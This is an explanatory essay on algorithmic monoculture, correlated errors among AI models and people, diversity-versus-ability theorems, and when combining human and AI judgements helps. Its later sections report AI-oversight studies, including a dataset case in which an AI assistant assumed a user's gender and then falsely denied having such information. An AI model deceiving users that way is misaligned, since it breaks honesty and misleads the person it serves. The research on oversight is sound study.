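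Shared evaluation also reduces the advantage of applying widely. Each extra application helps much more when colleges judge independently, because it brings another chance of a favourable estimate. Peng and Garg cite figures from the Common App, a form that many American colleges accept, showing that students who sent 15 or more applications in 2021–22 were 2.5 times as likely as others to have attended a private high school.

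These results assume that firms want the same qualities in an applicant. Peng and Garg expect shared evaluation to do more harm where firms want different things, because it would give less weight to strengths that only one firm values. Their model also leaves out the risk that a shared algorithm spreads racial or social bias to every employer.

### Rejected everywhere

Someone misjudged by one employer's algorithm can usually apply elsewhere, but that doesn't help if every employer uses the same algorithm. In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) called this problem outcome homogenisation, meaning the extent to which the same people get the same outcomes from different deployments. They suggested that even different systems might cause it if they share training data or an underlying model.

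One way to measure how often systems fail the same people is to divide the share of people whom every system fails by the share expected if their failures were independent. If three lenders each wrongly refuse 10 per cent of good borrowers, independent mistakes would leave one good borrower in a thousand without a loan. If all three use the same model, the figure is one in ten, a hundred times as many.

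*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* tested this by having 20 language models from five companies score 60 CVs against 30 job descriptions. In one simulation, firms with the same vacancy each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms chose at random, only about 0.3 per cent of applicants would get no interview. When the firms used a variety of language models, about 20 per cent got none, though some of those applicants may have been unsuitable for the job. If the firms had all shared one model, 75 per cent would have got none. Variety therefore helped a great deal, but the models' choices were still far from independent.

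In a further simulation, the firms filled their vacancies, and the results supported Peng and Garg's predictions. Applicants who sent 30 applications instead of one were about twice as likely to find a job when all firms used the same model, and about seven times as likely when firms ranked people at random. The firms hired the best people when each used one of the five companies' latest models from 2024, even though these models agreed more with one another than randomly chosen ones did. Accuracy apparently benefited the firms more than extra variety did. But the test of hiring quality used human ratings of only 30 CVs, and Jo and colleagues show that estimates of how much models agree beyond chance depend on the baseline.

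### Pressures on developers

The hiring models explain why customers might choose the same system, and commercial pressure may also lead developers to build similar ones. Training a leading model is so expensive that few companies attempt it, and sharing one system among many users spreads the cost. These companies compete for many of the same customers, who compare models on the same public leaderboards. Copying a rival's successful feature is less risky than trying something unusual, which may lower a model's ranking even if it brings benefits that the leaderboards don't measure.

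In 1929 the economist Harold Hotelling described a similar pull towards the middle. In the usual illustration, two ice-cream sellers on a 100-metre beach charge the same price, and customers walk to the nearer stall. If the stalls stand at 25 and 75 metres, each seller serves half the beach and the average walk is 12.5 metres. But the first seller can move to 70 metres and win everyone up to the 72.5-metre mark. The other responds, and they end up side by side in the middle, where each still serves half the beach but the average walk has doubled to 25 metres. Developers who aim at the average user have much the same incentive, but it is weaker because they can also compete on price or specialise in fields such as medicine or programming.

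### When sellers gain by being different

Raghavan (2024), who co-wrote the original hiring model, argues in *Competition and Diversity in Generative AI* that competition can instead reward difference. He considers people who use AI to make things such as advertisements, stories or pictures, which lose value when others offer the same thing. In his model, users of one tool can make its answers more or less varied, but they can't change how the tool ranks those answers.

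Suppose two sellers use a tool that can produce two designs. A seller who is alone in offering the first design earns 3, and one who is alone in offering the second earns 2. Two sellers with the same design split its earnings. Without competition, both would always choose the first design. With it, each seller chooses the first with a probability $p$ that makes the two designs pay equally well:

$$3\left(1 - \frac{p}{2}\right) = 2\left(1 - \frac{1-p}{2}\right)$$

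The left side is the first design's average earnings. The rival also makes that design with probability $p$, and when it does, it takes half the earnings. The right side is the same calculation for the second design. The solution is $p = 0.8$.

| Both sellers' choice | Chance of the first design | Total earned |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore competition | 1 | 3 |
| Respond to competition | 0.8 | 3.6 |
| Maximise the total | 0.6 | 3.8 |

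Competition achieves three-quarters of the possible gain. It doesn't achieve the rest because a seller who offers the popular design takes part of the rival's earnings, which benefits the seller but adds nothing to the total.

Raghavan proves that this pattern is general. Variety increases with more sellers or a heavier penalty for duplication, but it never exceeds the level that is best for society. The total value never falls below half of the best possible. As the number of sellers grows in the example, the split between the designs approaches 60 to 40, in proportion to their value. The best split approaches 50 to 50, because with many sellers the main loss comes when nobody happens to make one of the designs. Sellers choose the level of variety that is best for society only when a duplicated design earns nothing.

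A worse tool can also be useful if it is different. If a second tool favours the second design, a seller working alone would prefer the first tool, since 3 is more than 2. But two sellers can each use a different tool, which brings the total to 5, and neither would gain by switching.

Raghavan looked for the same effect in Scattergories, a game in which players name something in a category that starts with a given letter. Under the original rules only unique answers score, but in his main tests players who gave the same answer shared the credit. He simulated games of up to 15 players using six small language models and let the players choose each model's temperature. As the number of players rose, their best choice was a higher temperature, which gave more varied answers but more mistakes. The temperatures they chose were still at or below the level best for the group.

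The best model also depended on the number of players. With one player, Llama 3.1 gave a valid answer 92 per cent of the time and Phi-3.5 68 per cent. In larger games most players did better with Phi-3.5, because its less likely answers were valid more often than Llama's. Changing the prompt made much less difference than changing the model, even when the prompt asked for answers that nobody else would think of. A second experiment, with four image models making app icons, gave similar results, and the most accurate model did not capture the whole market.

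These calculations assumed ideal players, but real people may not notice that they are giving the same answers as everyone else. The scoring also treated "swordfish" and "sword fish" as different answers, which exaggerates variety. Still, the experiments show that the model that ranks highest when tested alone may not be the most useful in a competitive market.

The argument that competition rewards difference applies only where duplication reduces value. In Raghavan's example, teachers who use AI to write homework problems have no reason to avoid each other's problems until someone posts the solutions online. Similarly, a correct diagnosis is just as useful when another doctor has reached it too. Competition also does not protect people who don't choose the system, such as job applicants, who rarely have a say in which algorithm an employer uses.

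It is also unclear whether competition among users pushes developers to make their models different. Raghavan thinks it may, because a developer can win customers by filling a niche, and exclusive data becomes more valuable when it gives a model something its rivals lack. But leaderboards would have to reward such differences. On LMArena, for example, users choose between two anonymous answers. Raghavan suggests that if they chose among several, good but similar chatbots might split the vote and let a distinctive one rank higher.

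### What the remedies cost

One remedy is to use several suppliers, or to keep some human judgement alongside the algorithm. In the hiring example, the two firms' total is highest when one keeps its recruiter, but that firm expects 7.425 and could get 7.5 by switching to the algorithm. Someone would have to pay it at least 0.075 to keep the recruiter. The other firm expects 8.3 and could easily afford this, but has little reason to offer unless the first firm threatens to switch. A government that buys for many agencies is better placed to use several suppliers because it receives the whole gain. It would have to pay for extra contracts and testing, and would gain little if its suppliers' models made the same mistakes.

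Another remedy is to leave some decisions to chance, as Shomik Jain, Kathleen Creel and Ashia Wilson argued in 2024 for decisions that use machine learning to allocate scarce resources. If ten lenders share a credit score, an applicant who falls just below the cutoff at one may be refused by all of them. If each lender instead used its own lottery to approve half of its borderline applicants, the chance of ten refusals would be 1 in 1,024. A lottery will sometimes choose a worse borrower. The lender's expected loss is small when the score can barely distinguish the applicants, and grows as the lottery extends further from the cutoff. Unlike a second supplier, a lottery also adds no new information about applicants.

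In *Monoculture Robust Learning*, Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) ask whether a developer with one set of data can train several accurate predictors that rarely all fail the same person. The simplest method is to train each predictor on separate data. If a single predictor would misjudge a certain person 20 per cent of the time, three trained on independent samples would all misjudge that person only 0.8 per cent of the time. But the developer needs three times as much data to make each of the three as accurate as the single predictor.

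Cohen and colleagues prove that no general method avoids this need for more data. If 1 per cent of good borrowers belong to a group with an unusual work history, a sample of 100 borrowers has a 37 per cent chance of including none of them, and every predictor trained on that sample may then reject the whole group. With 500 borrowers, the chance is below 1 per cent. In the worst case, each further tenfold reduction in the chance of joint failure requires at least a fixed amount of additional data.

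Some failures come instead from random choices during training, such as a network's starting values, and a developer can reduce these by training again on the same data. Cohen and colleagues show that this works for a replicable learner, meaning one whose predictions rarely change when it gets a new sample but makes the same random choices. Let $q$ be the chance that one predictor misjudges a given person, and $r$ the chance that its prediction for that person changes with a new sample. If $q$ is below one half, then for a share of at least $1-\sqrt{r}$ of samples, the chance that $k$ predictors all fail the person is at most

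$$(2q + \sqrt{r})^k$$

For three predictors, with $q$ = 0.1 and $r$ = 0.01, this limit is 2.7 per cent, and it holds for at least 90 per cent of samples. With three independent samples, the figure would be 0.1 per cent. Making a learner this stable also takes so much data that Cohen and colleagues recommend separate samples unless the developer needs replicability for another reason.

A developer who can't collect more data can still split the existing data. Under some assumptions, including that a perfect rule exists for the learner to find, two predictors trained on separate halves have a better guarantee against joint failure than one predictor trained on all the data and used twice. The proofs cover yes-or-no predictions and don't address predictors that share a pretrained component, as systems built on one language model do. Splitting the data also makes each predictor less accurate,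 so a lender choosing for itself would prefer the one trained on all the data. A regulator or the developer would probably have to require the split.

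## When difference improves a group's answers

A second supplier, a separate set of training data and a human recruiter all cost money, so it matters how much better a varied group's answers are. That depends partly on whether the group averages its members' estimates, takes a vote, or has each member try to improve on the best solution so far. A person with an AI adviser also may not know how good the advice is.

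### Averaging estimates

Suppose $n$ people estimate a quantity whose true value is $t$. Call their estimates $x_i$ and the average of those estimates $m$. We can split each person's error into their distance from the average and the average's distance from the truth:

$$x_i - t = (x_i - m) + (m - t)$$

Squaring both sides gives

$$(x_i - t)^2 = (x_i - m)^2 + 2(x_i - m)(m - t) + (m - t)^2$$

Now take the mean over all $n$ people. The middle term vanishes, because the distances above and below the average cancel out. Rearranging leaves

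$$(m-t)^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (x_i - t)^2 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (x_i - m)^2$$

The Diversity Prediction Theorem states that the squared error of a group's average estimate equals the members' mean squared error minus the variance of their estimates. The variance is therefore exactly how much averaging reduces squared error, compared with the members' mean.

The table works through three pairs of guesses when the truth is 100.

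| Guesses | Average | Members' mean squared error | Spread | Squared error of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 and 114 | 102 | 148 | 144 | 4 |
| 114 and 116 | 115 | 226 | 1 | 225 |
| 114 and 138 | 126 | 820 | 144 | 676 |

The guesses 114 and 138 are as widely spread as 90 and 114, but their average is off by 26 instead of 2. Their average is also further off than that of 114 and 116, which hardly differ. Moving the higher guess from 116 to 138 added 143 to the spread but 594 to the members' mean squared error.

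Romaniega (2023), in *Fatal Errors and Misuse of Mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, objects that advocates of diversity overlook the different roles of ability and diversity in this identity. If every member is perfectly accurate, the average must be too. Diversity can't guarantee this, because it can never exceed the members' mean squared error, and increasing it usually increases that error too.

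The identity also doesn't guarantee that the average beats the best member. Someone who knew to trust the guess of 114 would do better than the average of 114 and 116. A simple average of two guesses beats the better one only when the two guesses fall on opposite sides of the truth and the larger error is less than three times the smaller. Guesses of 90 and 114 meet both conditions, but 90 and 135 average 112.5, which is further from the truth than 90.

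### What correlation costs

A group that answers many questions needs its errors to cancel regularly. Suppose $n$ sources are equally accurate, with mean squared error $v$, and none tends to guess too high or too low overall. If the errors of any two have correlation $r$, the mean squared error of their average is

$$\frac{nv + n(n-1)rv}{n^2} = v\,\frac{1+(n-1)r}{n}$$

Independent sources would do better. With $k$ of them, the figure would be $v/k$, and setting the two equal shows how many independent sources the group is worth:

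$$k = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}$$

Ten sources whose errors have a correlation of 0.6 are worth about 1.6 independent ones, and ten at 0.2 are worth about 3.6. As a group grows, its value approaches $1/r$ independent sources, where $r$ is the correlation, so even a million sources at 0.6 are worth no more than two at 0.2, or about 1.67 independent ones. A correlation of 0.6 is realistic for AI, since Shi and colleagues found 0.60 between two developers' models. However, they scored answers as right or wrong, and the formula is exact only for averages of numerical estimates.

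A less accurate partner can therefore be the better choice. If a model has a mean squared error of 1, averaging its estimates with those of an equally accurate model reduces the error to 0.8 when the two models' errors are correlated at 0.6. Averaging them with the estimates of a person whose error is 1.5 reduces it to 0.75 when the person's errors are correlated with the model's at 0.2. If the person's error were 1.7, however, the second model would be the better partner.

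Averaging does nothing about a bias that all the sources share, however many of them there are.

Voting has similar limits. Condorcet proved in 1785 that if voters choose independently between two options, and each is more likely than not to be right, the majority becomes more reliable as the group grows. If each voter is right 60 per cent of the time, a majority of three is right 65 per cent of the time, and a majority of 101 is right about 98 per cent of the time. If they all copy one person, the majority is right only as often as that person is.

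Karge (2025), in *When Diversity in Voting Trumps Ability*, works out how much copying outweighs how much competence. Each voter in his model follows an opinion leader with probability $\pi$ and otherwise votes independently. Competence is the margin $\Delta p$ by which independent voters are more likely to approve the right option than any wrong one. In the worst case, when the leader backs only wrong options, reducing $\pi$ by $\varepsilon$ does at least as much good as raising the margin by $\lambda$ if

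$$\varepsilon \ge \frac{\lambda(1-\pi)}{1+\Delta p}$$

With a 10 per cent chance of following the leader and a margin of 40 points, raising competence by 10 points helps as much as cutting the chance of following by about 6.4 points. A point of independence therefore helps more than a point of competence when the leader is wrong. Following does no such harm when the leader is right. A popular AI model could act as the leader if many voters consulted it.

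### Building on one another's solutions

Averages and votes combine many answers, but in problem solving one member's improvement can be enough if the others recognise it. Page argues in *Making the Difference* that diversity helps here through superadditivity, meaning that different ways of thinking can achieve more together than separately.

The best-known version of this argument is Hong and Page's *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004). In their simulation, 2,000 possible solutions lie on a circle, each with a random value between 0 and 100. A problem solver is a list of three step sizes, such as 1, 4 and 11. For each step size, it checks the solution that many places ahead and moves there if the value is higher. It stops when none of its steps leads to a higher value. In a group, each member starts where the previous one stopped,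 and the group stops only when no member can find a higher value.

Hong and Page compared the individually best solvers with solvers chosen at random. The figures are averages over 50 trials.

| Group | Best solvers | Random solvers |
|---|---|---|
| Ten members, steps of up to 12 | 92.56 | 94.53 |
| Twenty members, steps of up to 12 | 93.78 | 94.72 |
| Ten members, steps of up to 20 | 93.52 | 96.08 |

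The best solvers tended to use the same steps and so got stuck in the same places. Even the worst solvers were competent, so the random groups gave up little individual ability. In one typical run, the best solver scored 87.3 alone and the worst 84.3.

A smaller example, adapted from one in Romaniega's critique, shows the mechanism. Four plans are worth 25, 50, 75 and 100. For each of three people, the table gives the value of the plan they end up with from each starting plan.

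| Solver | From 25 | From 50 | From 75 | From 100 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 50 | 50 | 100 | 100 | 75 |
| Ben | 25 | 75 | 75 | 100 | 68.75 |
| Cal | 50 | 50 | 75 | 100 | 68.75 |

Ann is the best of the three, but two people who think exactly like her still average 75, because both get stuck on the plan worth 50. Ben and Cal together average 81.25, because Cal can improve the plan worth 25 and Ben can improve the one worth 50. Ann and Ben always reach 100. Ann and Cal do no better than Ann alone, even though they think differently, because Ann can already make the only improvement Cal knows.

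Hong and Page also published a theorem, which makes these assumptions:

- No solver ever moves to a worse solution, and none gains anything by trying again from where they stopped.
- No solver finds the best solution from every starting point.
- For every solution except the best, some solver will move from it to a different one.
- One solver has a higher average score than all the others.

The theorem compares two groups of the same size. One is drawn at random from the available types of solver, with repeats allowed, and the other consists of the best performers in a much larger random draw. According to the theorem, with probability one there are sizes for the group and the larger draw at which the random group does better. Hong and Page reason that a big enough random group will contain every type, so it can't get stuck below the best solution. The best performers in a big enough draw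 will all be copies of the single best type, so they get stuck wherever one copy would.

### The dispute over the theorem

In a 2007 book, Page wrote that the theorem was no more open to dispute than 1 + 1 = 2. The political theorist Hélène Landemore used the theorem to argue that democracies can make better decisions than a few experts. The mathematician Abigail Thompson argued in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014) that it was wrong as stated and trivial once corrected.

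The mistake concerns solutions of equal value. Hong and Page assumed that some solver will always move away from a solution that isn't the best, and took this to mean that some solver can always improve on it. But a solver may move between two equally good solutions without improving anything, so the whole group can fail to reach the best solution even when the assumptions hold. Thompson showed that the proof works if every solution has a different value. She then restated the theorem using a die whose faces stand for six types of solver. Fifty rolls will almost certainly include all six types. Ten thousand rolls will include well over fifty copies of the best type, so the best fifty performers will all be of that type. Unsurprisingly, a group with all six types, including the best, outperforms fifty copies of the best one. Thompson saw no lesson here for hiring, because an employer can't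 choose fifty people from six applicants.

She also objected to the simulation, which doesn't meet the theorem's assumptions because all the solvers can get stuck on the second-best solution if the best is out of reach. When she assembled groups with the highest possible diversity score, they did worse than the median of 200 random groups. In her view, the simulation illustrated that randomness is useful in algorithms, which was already well known.

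In *Diversity, Ability, and Democracy* (2017), Kuehn called Thompson's mathematical criticisms incorrect, misleading or irrelevant to the theorem's validity, and said she had not appreciated how social scientists use mathematics. He did see considerable value in her point about randomness. But the objection about ties was sound, and later defenders of the theorem accepted the extra condition.

In *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities*, Grim, Singer and colleagues (2019) reply convincingly to the point about randomness. Hong and Page's diversity score compares two lists place by place, so it rates the steps 1, 2, 3 and 3, 1, 2 as completely different, although both solvers use the same three steps. Grim and colleagues instead chose groups that covered as many different step sizes as possible. These groups were not random, and they did significantly better than random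 ones because they had more ways to get unstuck.

The same researchers repeated the original comparison on 1,000 random arrangements of values, which they call landscapes. Groups of nine random solvers beat the nine best in 97.6 per cent of runs. But doing well on one random landscape does not predict doing well on the next, so the "best" solvers were the luckiest, whereas experts should also be good at new problems of the same kind.

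Grim and colleagues therefore smoothed the landscapes so that neighbouring solutions had similar values. They gave random values to spaced-out points and drew straight lines between them. Solvers who did well on one smooth landscape now tended to do well on another. With steps of up to 12, groups of the best solvers did better than random groups once the average spacing passed about four places. The difference was small. With a spacing of six, the best solvers scored 0.760 and the random groups 0.756. Random groups did better again when the range of possible steps was at least about three times the spacing, and increasing the group size also favoured them.

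Romaniega argues more broadly that the theorem needs a solver who can improve a solution where others fail, and that calling this diversity hides the fact that it is a kind of ability. When he replaced some of the assumptions, including the one about copies, with ones he considers more realistic, he got a theorem in which ability beats diversity. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* replicates Hong and Page's models and concludes that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but that these models give no reliable evidence of when.

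A group still benefits from a member who can make progress where the others are stuck, but you can't identify that member from a list of individual scores. To choose a partner for Ann, for example, you would need to know where Ann fails.

Thompson's objection about copies has less force for AI, because a company can easily run fifty copies of the best model, whereas no employer can hire fifty copies of the best applicant. Extra copies can still help, since Li and colleagues' model solved many more competition problems in 128 attempts than in one. But if the model lacks an idea altogether, more copies are unlikely to supply it, while a different model or a person might.

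The theorem also assumes that everyone agrees on how good each solution is and can recognise an improvement. A mathematician can check an AI's proof, and a programmer can run its code. A manager with two conflicting forecasts for next year has no such test, so the group may not adopt the better one.

### An adviser of unknown quality

In *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, Byun and Wilder (2026) study when someone in the manager's position, who doesn't know how good an AI's predictions are, can still be certain of gaining from them.

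Suppose a scientist wants to predict the result $t$ of an experiment. Her own estimate is $H$ and the AI's is $A$. She can easily collect thousands of the AI's estimates, so she knows how much they vary and how closely they follow hers. She can't tell how closely they follow the actual results without running the experiments. $t$, $H$ and $A$ all average zero, and she has scaled $H$ so that it is her best prediction when she ignores the AI.

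She could instead predict $H + bA$, where $b$ is a positive weight. This changes her mean squared error by

$$b^2\,\text{Var}(A) - 2b\,\text{Cov}(t-H,\,A)$$

The variance of $A$ measures how much the AI's estimates vary. The covariance measures how much $A$ rises and falls with $t-H$, the part of the result that her own estimate misses. A small enough positive weight on $A$ always improves her predictions if the covariance is positive, but any positive weight makes them worse if it is negative.

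Byun and Wilder show that

$$\text{Cov}(t-H,A) = s\,\text{Cov}(t,A) - \text{Cov}(H,A \mid t)$$

Here $s$ is the noise share of her estimate, meaning the fraction of its variance that remains once the truth is fixed. The last term is the shared error, or how far the two estimates still move together once the truth is fixed. Let $\delta$ be the lowest covariance between the AI and the truth that she thinks possible, and $\gamma$ the highest shared error. There is a positive weight that guarantees an improvement if and only if

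$$\gamma < \delta s$$

If $\delta$ is 0.4 and half the variance in her estimates is noise, the limit on shared error is 0.2. A scientist with less noise in her estimates would face a tighter limit, because more of what the AI knows would be known to her already. The largest reduction in error she can be sure of is $(\delta s - \gamma)^2/\text{Var}(A)$. If $t$ and $A$ each have a variance of 1, her own mean squared error is 0.5, and she could guarantee the following:

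| Highest shared error | Her error with the AI's help |
|---|---|
| −0.1 | 0.41 |
| 0 | 0.46 |
| 0.1 | 0.49 |
| 0.2 or more | No guaranteed improvement |

A simpler, equivalent condition follows from the same formulas, which is that it must be certain that the AI's estimates covary more with the truth than with her own estimates. This is why agreement is so hard to interpret. If the AI often agrees with her, both may be right, or both may be making the same mistakes. The less accurate the AI is, the more of their agreement must be shared error.

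If she knew exactly how the AI's estimates related to the truth, she would gain from any information they added to her own. She could even give the AI's answers a negative weight if they mostly reflected a mistake she shared. Without knowing this, she can't tell whether to move towards the AI's answer or away from it.

Byun and Wilder also show that, under the same condition, the AI won't worsen yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to fund an experiment, if the scientist overrules her own judgement only when even a pessimistic estimate supports doing so. The AI can improve these decisions when it is better than the pessimistic estimate. The result for predictions also holds without bell-shaped errors, provided that the AI's estimates reliably rise with the truth and its errors don't tend to rise with hers. In a simulation with an error correlation of 0.8, the AI helped only once the person's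 estimates were noisier than the AI's. Byun and Wilder regard such cases as closer to automation than to partnership. They compare the pair only with the person alone, so their guarantee is weaker than complementarity as defined here, which requires the pair to beat the AI too.

### Forecasts and survey experiments

Byun and Wilder tested whether real errors meet the condition by comparing human predictions with those of GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini, two OpenAI models from 2025. They used 7,383 human forecasts from ForecastBench and predictions for 43 social science survey experiments from a project called TESS. They then tried several prompts, including one that asked for contrarian reasoning and one that asked the model to predict and correct people's mistakes.

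In the table, the person's error is what remains after the best possible rescaling of the human predictions.

| Data and prompt | Error correlation | Person's error | Error with the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| ForecastBench, ordinary | 0.963 | 0.154 | 0.154 |
| ForecastBench, correct people's mistakes | 0.995 | 0.154 | 0.154 |
| ForecastBench, contrarian | 0.498 | 0.154 | 0.153 |
| TESS, ordinary | 0.216 | 0.00524 | 0.00510 |
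| TESS, correct people's mistakes | 0.175 | 0.00524 | 0.00520 |
| TESS, contrarian | −0.338 | 0.00524 | 0.00490 |

Human and model errors were positively correlated in both datasets under the ordinary prompt. Across 12 combinations of prompt and task, only the contrarian prompt on TESS made the correlation negative. That prompt also raised the model's own error from 0.0285 to 0.0351. The combined predictions still improved, but they were only about 6 per cent better than the person's alone. Byun and Wilder conclude that developers may have to train models to complement people, since prompts don't reliably produce the right kind of errors.

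The correlation of 0.963 needs some caution. If an error is the forecast minus the outcome, two forecasters who say 50 per cent to every yes-or-no question will have perfectly correlated errors, because both miss by the same half each time, even if they share no mistaken belief about the world. Before rescaling, the human forecasts also had an error of 0.514, about twice what anyone would get by always saying 50 per cent. The smaller correlation in TESS, where the outcomes are effect sizes, is probably better evidence of how much people's and models' mistakes overlap.

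Rescaling the human predictions helped far more than adding the AI did. On TESS, it halved their error, from 0.0104 to 0.00524. Anyone with a record of past predictions and outcomes could look for such a correction before consulting a model.

A record of this kind would also reduce the scientist's uncertainty about the AI. Suppose she finds that the AI's estimates have a covariance of 0.5 with her own, but she can assume a covariance of only 0.4 with the truth. She then has no guarantee of gaining from the AI. If a trial on completed experiments convinced her that the covariance with the truth was at least 0.6, she would have that guarantee, even though neither she nor the AI had changed how they made predictions.

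## Whether people and AI systems do better together

Someone who knows that an AI makes different mistakes from her own still has to decide, case by case, whether to believe the AI or herself. Whether people and AI systems make mistakes on different items is therefore a separate question from whether anyone can use those differences to get more answers right. The evidence on the first question is fairly good. Attempts to use the differences have produced a few clear successes and many small gains or none.

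### Different mistakes

Shi and colleagues assembled what they believe is the largest set of tasks for testing whether people and AI systems do better together in AI oversight, with 3,957 items from eight datasets. Some items were about whether an AI assistant had deceived its user, or whether a household robot should refuse an instruction. Others were about facts, cultural customs or which of two replies a user had preferred. The researchers recruited 416 raters online. Three raters answered each item without help, and their most common answer counted as the human one. The main model was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6.

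| | Sonnet right | Sonnet wrong |
|---|---|---|
| People right | 49.8% | 12.7% |
| People wrong | 15.5% | 22.0% |

People were right on 62.5 per cent of items and Sonnet on 65.3 per cent. At least one of them was right on 78.0 per cent (the oracle accuracy), because people had the right answer on 12.7 per cent of items that Sonnet got wrong. If their errors had been independent, both would have been wrong on only 13 per cent of items (0.375 × 0.347), and oracle accuracy would have been 87 per cent. So many of the same items are hard for both people and models. The overlap is even greater between Sonnet and Google's Gemini 3 Flash, the two models whose correlation of 0.60 was reported earlier, compared with 0.41 between people and models. On seven of the eight datasets, people corrected more of Sonnet's mistakes than Gemini did, although they were slightly less accurate than Gemini overall.

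Some of the differences between people and Sonnet run mostly in one direction. On one group of robot tasks, people refused 48 unsafe instructions that Sonnet accepted, while Sonnet refused only two that people accepted. In a set of conversations about insider trading, Sonnet wrongly accused an AI of deception 31 times when people cleared it, and people made the opposite mistake twice.

Shi and colleagues chose datasets on which both people and models would make mistakes, and left out any on which a trial model reached 70 per cent, so the 12.7 per cent does not estimate what people would add to AI oversight in general. They dropped a test of finding hidden flaws in computer code because the model already scored 95.8 per cent, which left people almost nothing to correct. The comparison may also understate what people can do, since the raters were paid online workers rather than specialists.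 But neither model was its developer's strongest, and it took three people to match them. On the cultural questions, a single rater was right 60 per cent of the time and a committee of three 71 per cent.

### Choosing which answer to believe

Without the answer key, a rule has to guess which side is right, and a wrong guess replaces a good answer with a bad one. In the table above, exactly one side was right on 28.2 per cent of items. If a rule picks the right side on a share $p$ of those, its overall accuracy in percentage points is

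$$49.8 + 28.2\,p$$

Always accepting Sonnet's answer gives a $p$ of 0.55 and an accuracy of 65.3 per cent. A rule would have to pick the right side 73 per cent of the time to gain five points.

Shi and colleagues tried three kinds of rule for choosing between human and model answers. One took the answer from whichever side was more confident, another used the human answer when the model's confidence fell below a threshold, and the last used both sides' confidence to predict which was more likely to be right. They measured the model's confidence in several ways, such as asking for it or checking how often the model repeated its answer. Across 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and partner, the chosen answers scored an average of 0.3 points below the better single source, even though the scoring generously used whichever rule did best on the test items for each combination.

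That average gives every combination equal weight, however many questions it covers. Pooled over the 3,163 held-out questions, believing the more confident side did gain about 0.9 points when unaided people were paired with either model. The oracle would have gained 12 points with Sonnet and 13 with Gemini, so the rule achieved roughly a fourteenth of the possible gain.

The main problem is that confidence is a poor guide to who is right. In a random pair of one right and one wrong answer from Sonnet, its stated confidence was higher for the right answer 73 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. The figure was 68 per cent for Gemini, and 64 per cent for the level of agreement among the human raters.

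Relying on confidence also fails when a wrong answer is given with certainty, which is when a correction would be most useful. On unsafe robot tasks, Sonnet gave the same wrong answer on all five attempts in 39 cases where the people were right. The people were unanimous too, but the rule broke ties in favour of the model, so it got all 39 wrong. On some logic puzzles, two of three raters wrongly answered "unknown" for every part and outvoted a model that was less consistent but correct.

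Shi and colleagues tested a rule based on the question itself. A language model read each question and assigned it to a person or an AI, using patterns from an earlier study of where people had the advantage. The results were about a point worse than leaving everything to the AI, a difference small enough to be chance. People's advantages in the earlier study apparently didn't carry over to the new tasks, which is discouraging for anyone hoping to make a permanent list of what people are good at.

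### What help does to human judgement

Another approach is to let people see the AI's work before they answer. Shi and colleagues tested two versions. In one, Sonnet gave raters up to three possible answers with a short reason for each. The answers were in random order and Sonnet's top choice wasn't marked, to discourage raters from simply following it. In the other, Gemini split the task into smaller questions, filled in the answers for which it had high confidence and left the rest to the rater.

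| Help | Overall accuracy | Where the model was wrong | Where the model was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible answers from Sonnet | 62.5% to 61.7% | 36.7% to 20.6% | Up 7.3 points |
| Smaller questions from Gemini | 62.5% to 64.5% | 36.2% to 21.8% | Up 11.5 points |

Overall accuracy hardly changed, but the raters' answers became much more like the model's. Without help, raters were right and Sonnet wrong on 12.7 per cent of all items. With Sonnet's list, this fell to about 7.1 per cent, because raters were right on only 20.6 per cent of the 34.7 per cent of items that Sonnet got wrong. Oracle accuracy, the share of items that either the rater or Sonnet got right, fell from 78.0 to 72.4 per cent. Gemini's help raised the raters' own scores by two points, so an employer who checked only those scores would think the help was working and would not notice that raters caught far fewer of the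 model's errors. On detailed unsafe plans for the robot, raters' accuracy fell from 89.7 per cent to 81.2 with one kind of help and 84.9 with the other.

On one deception dataset, when Sonnet's top answer was wrong but another on its list was right, raters who picked from the list chose the right one only 11 per cent of the time. In one conversation from that dataset, an AI assistant answered a question about eating disorders in a way that assumed the user was male, then claimed to have no information about the user's gender. All three unaided raters recognised this as deception. Sonnet's list included that reading, but two of the three raters who saw the list said the assistant had not been deceptive.

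Splitting up the task left people with less to do than the design intended. On the cultural questions, Gemini filled in 96 per cent of the smaller questions, and in 86.5 per cent of sessions it left none blank. Most raters were therefore checking a finished answer, even though the screen presented it as a series of steps.

These comparisons are weaker evidence than an experiment, because different people took part in each condition and the records do not show that they were assigned at random. The helpers also worked without web search, while the models used for comparison had it on two datasets. That may explain part of the largest drop, 26.3 points on factual questions with Sonnet's list. On a small dataset about bias and fairness, however, both kinds of help raised accuracy by more than 30 points. The shift towards the model still appeared with two quite different kinds of help, so it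 is less likely to be the result of one bad design.

Two remedies seem worth trying. One is to show people the evidence an AI has found but not its conclusion. Shi and colleagues cite earlier work by Jain and colleagues in which raters relied on an AI more sensibly this way. The other is for organisations to have people commit to an answer before they see the AI's, which would at least record their independent judgement even if they then dropped it.

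### Crowds of scientists and crowds of models

Human and AI predictions can also be averaged, which avoids having to judge which source is right for each item. *Artificial intelligences and human scientists exhibit complementary strengths in theory building* tested how much people and models gain from averaging. The study, mentioned earlier for its finding that human theories were more varied, also collected predictions from 73 scientists and 25 language models. Thirteen of the scientists were professors in the social sciences, and the other 60 were doctoral students in fields ranging from psychology to statistics and engineering.

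Each contributor predicted which features distinguish academic papers that discuss racial or gender inequality from papers that don't. They chose five from a list of 13, such as the journal's field or the estimated share of female authors, and said whether each made such a discussion more or less likely. They also chose, from the 78 possible pairs of features, three that they expected to matter in combination. The correct answers came from a statistical analysis of tens of thousands of papers.

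Write a contributor's choices as a list $P$ with 1 for each feature expected to make the discussion more likely, −1 for each expected to make it less likely and 0 for the rest. Write the correct answers the same way as $b$. The score is

$$\frac{P \cdot b}{\lVert P \rVert \, \lVert b \rVert}$$

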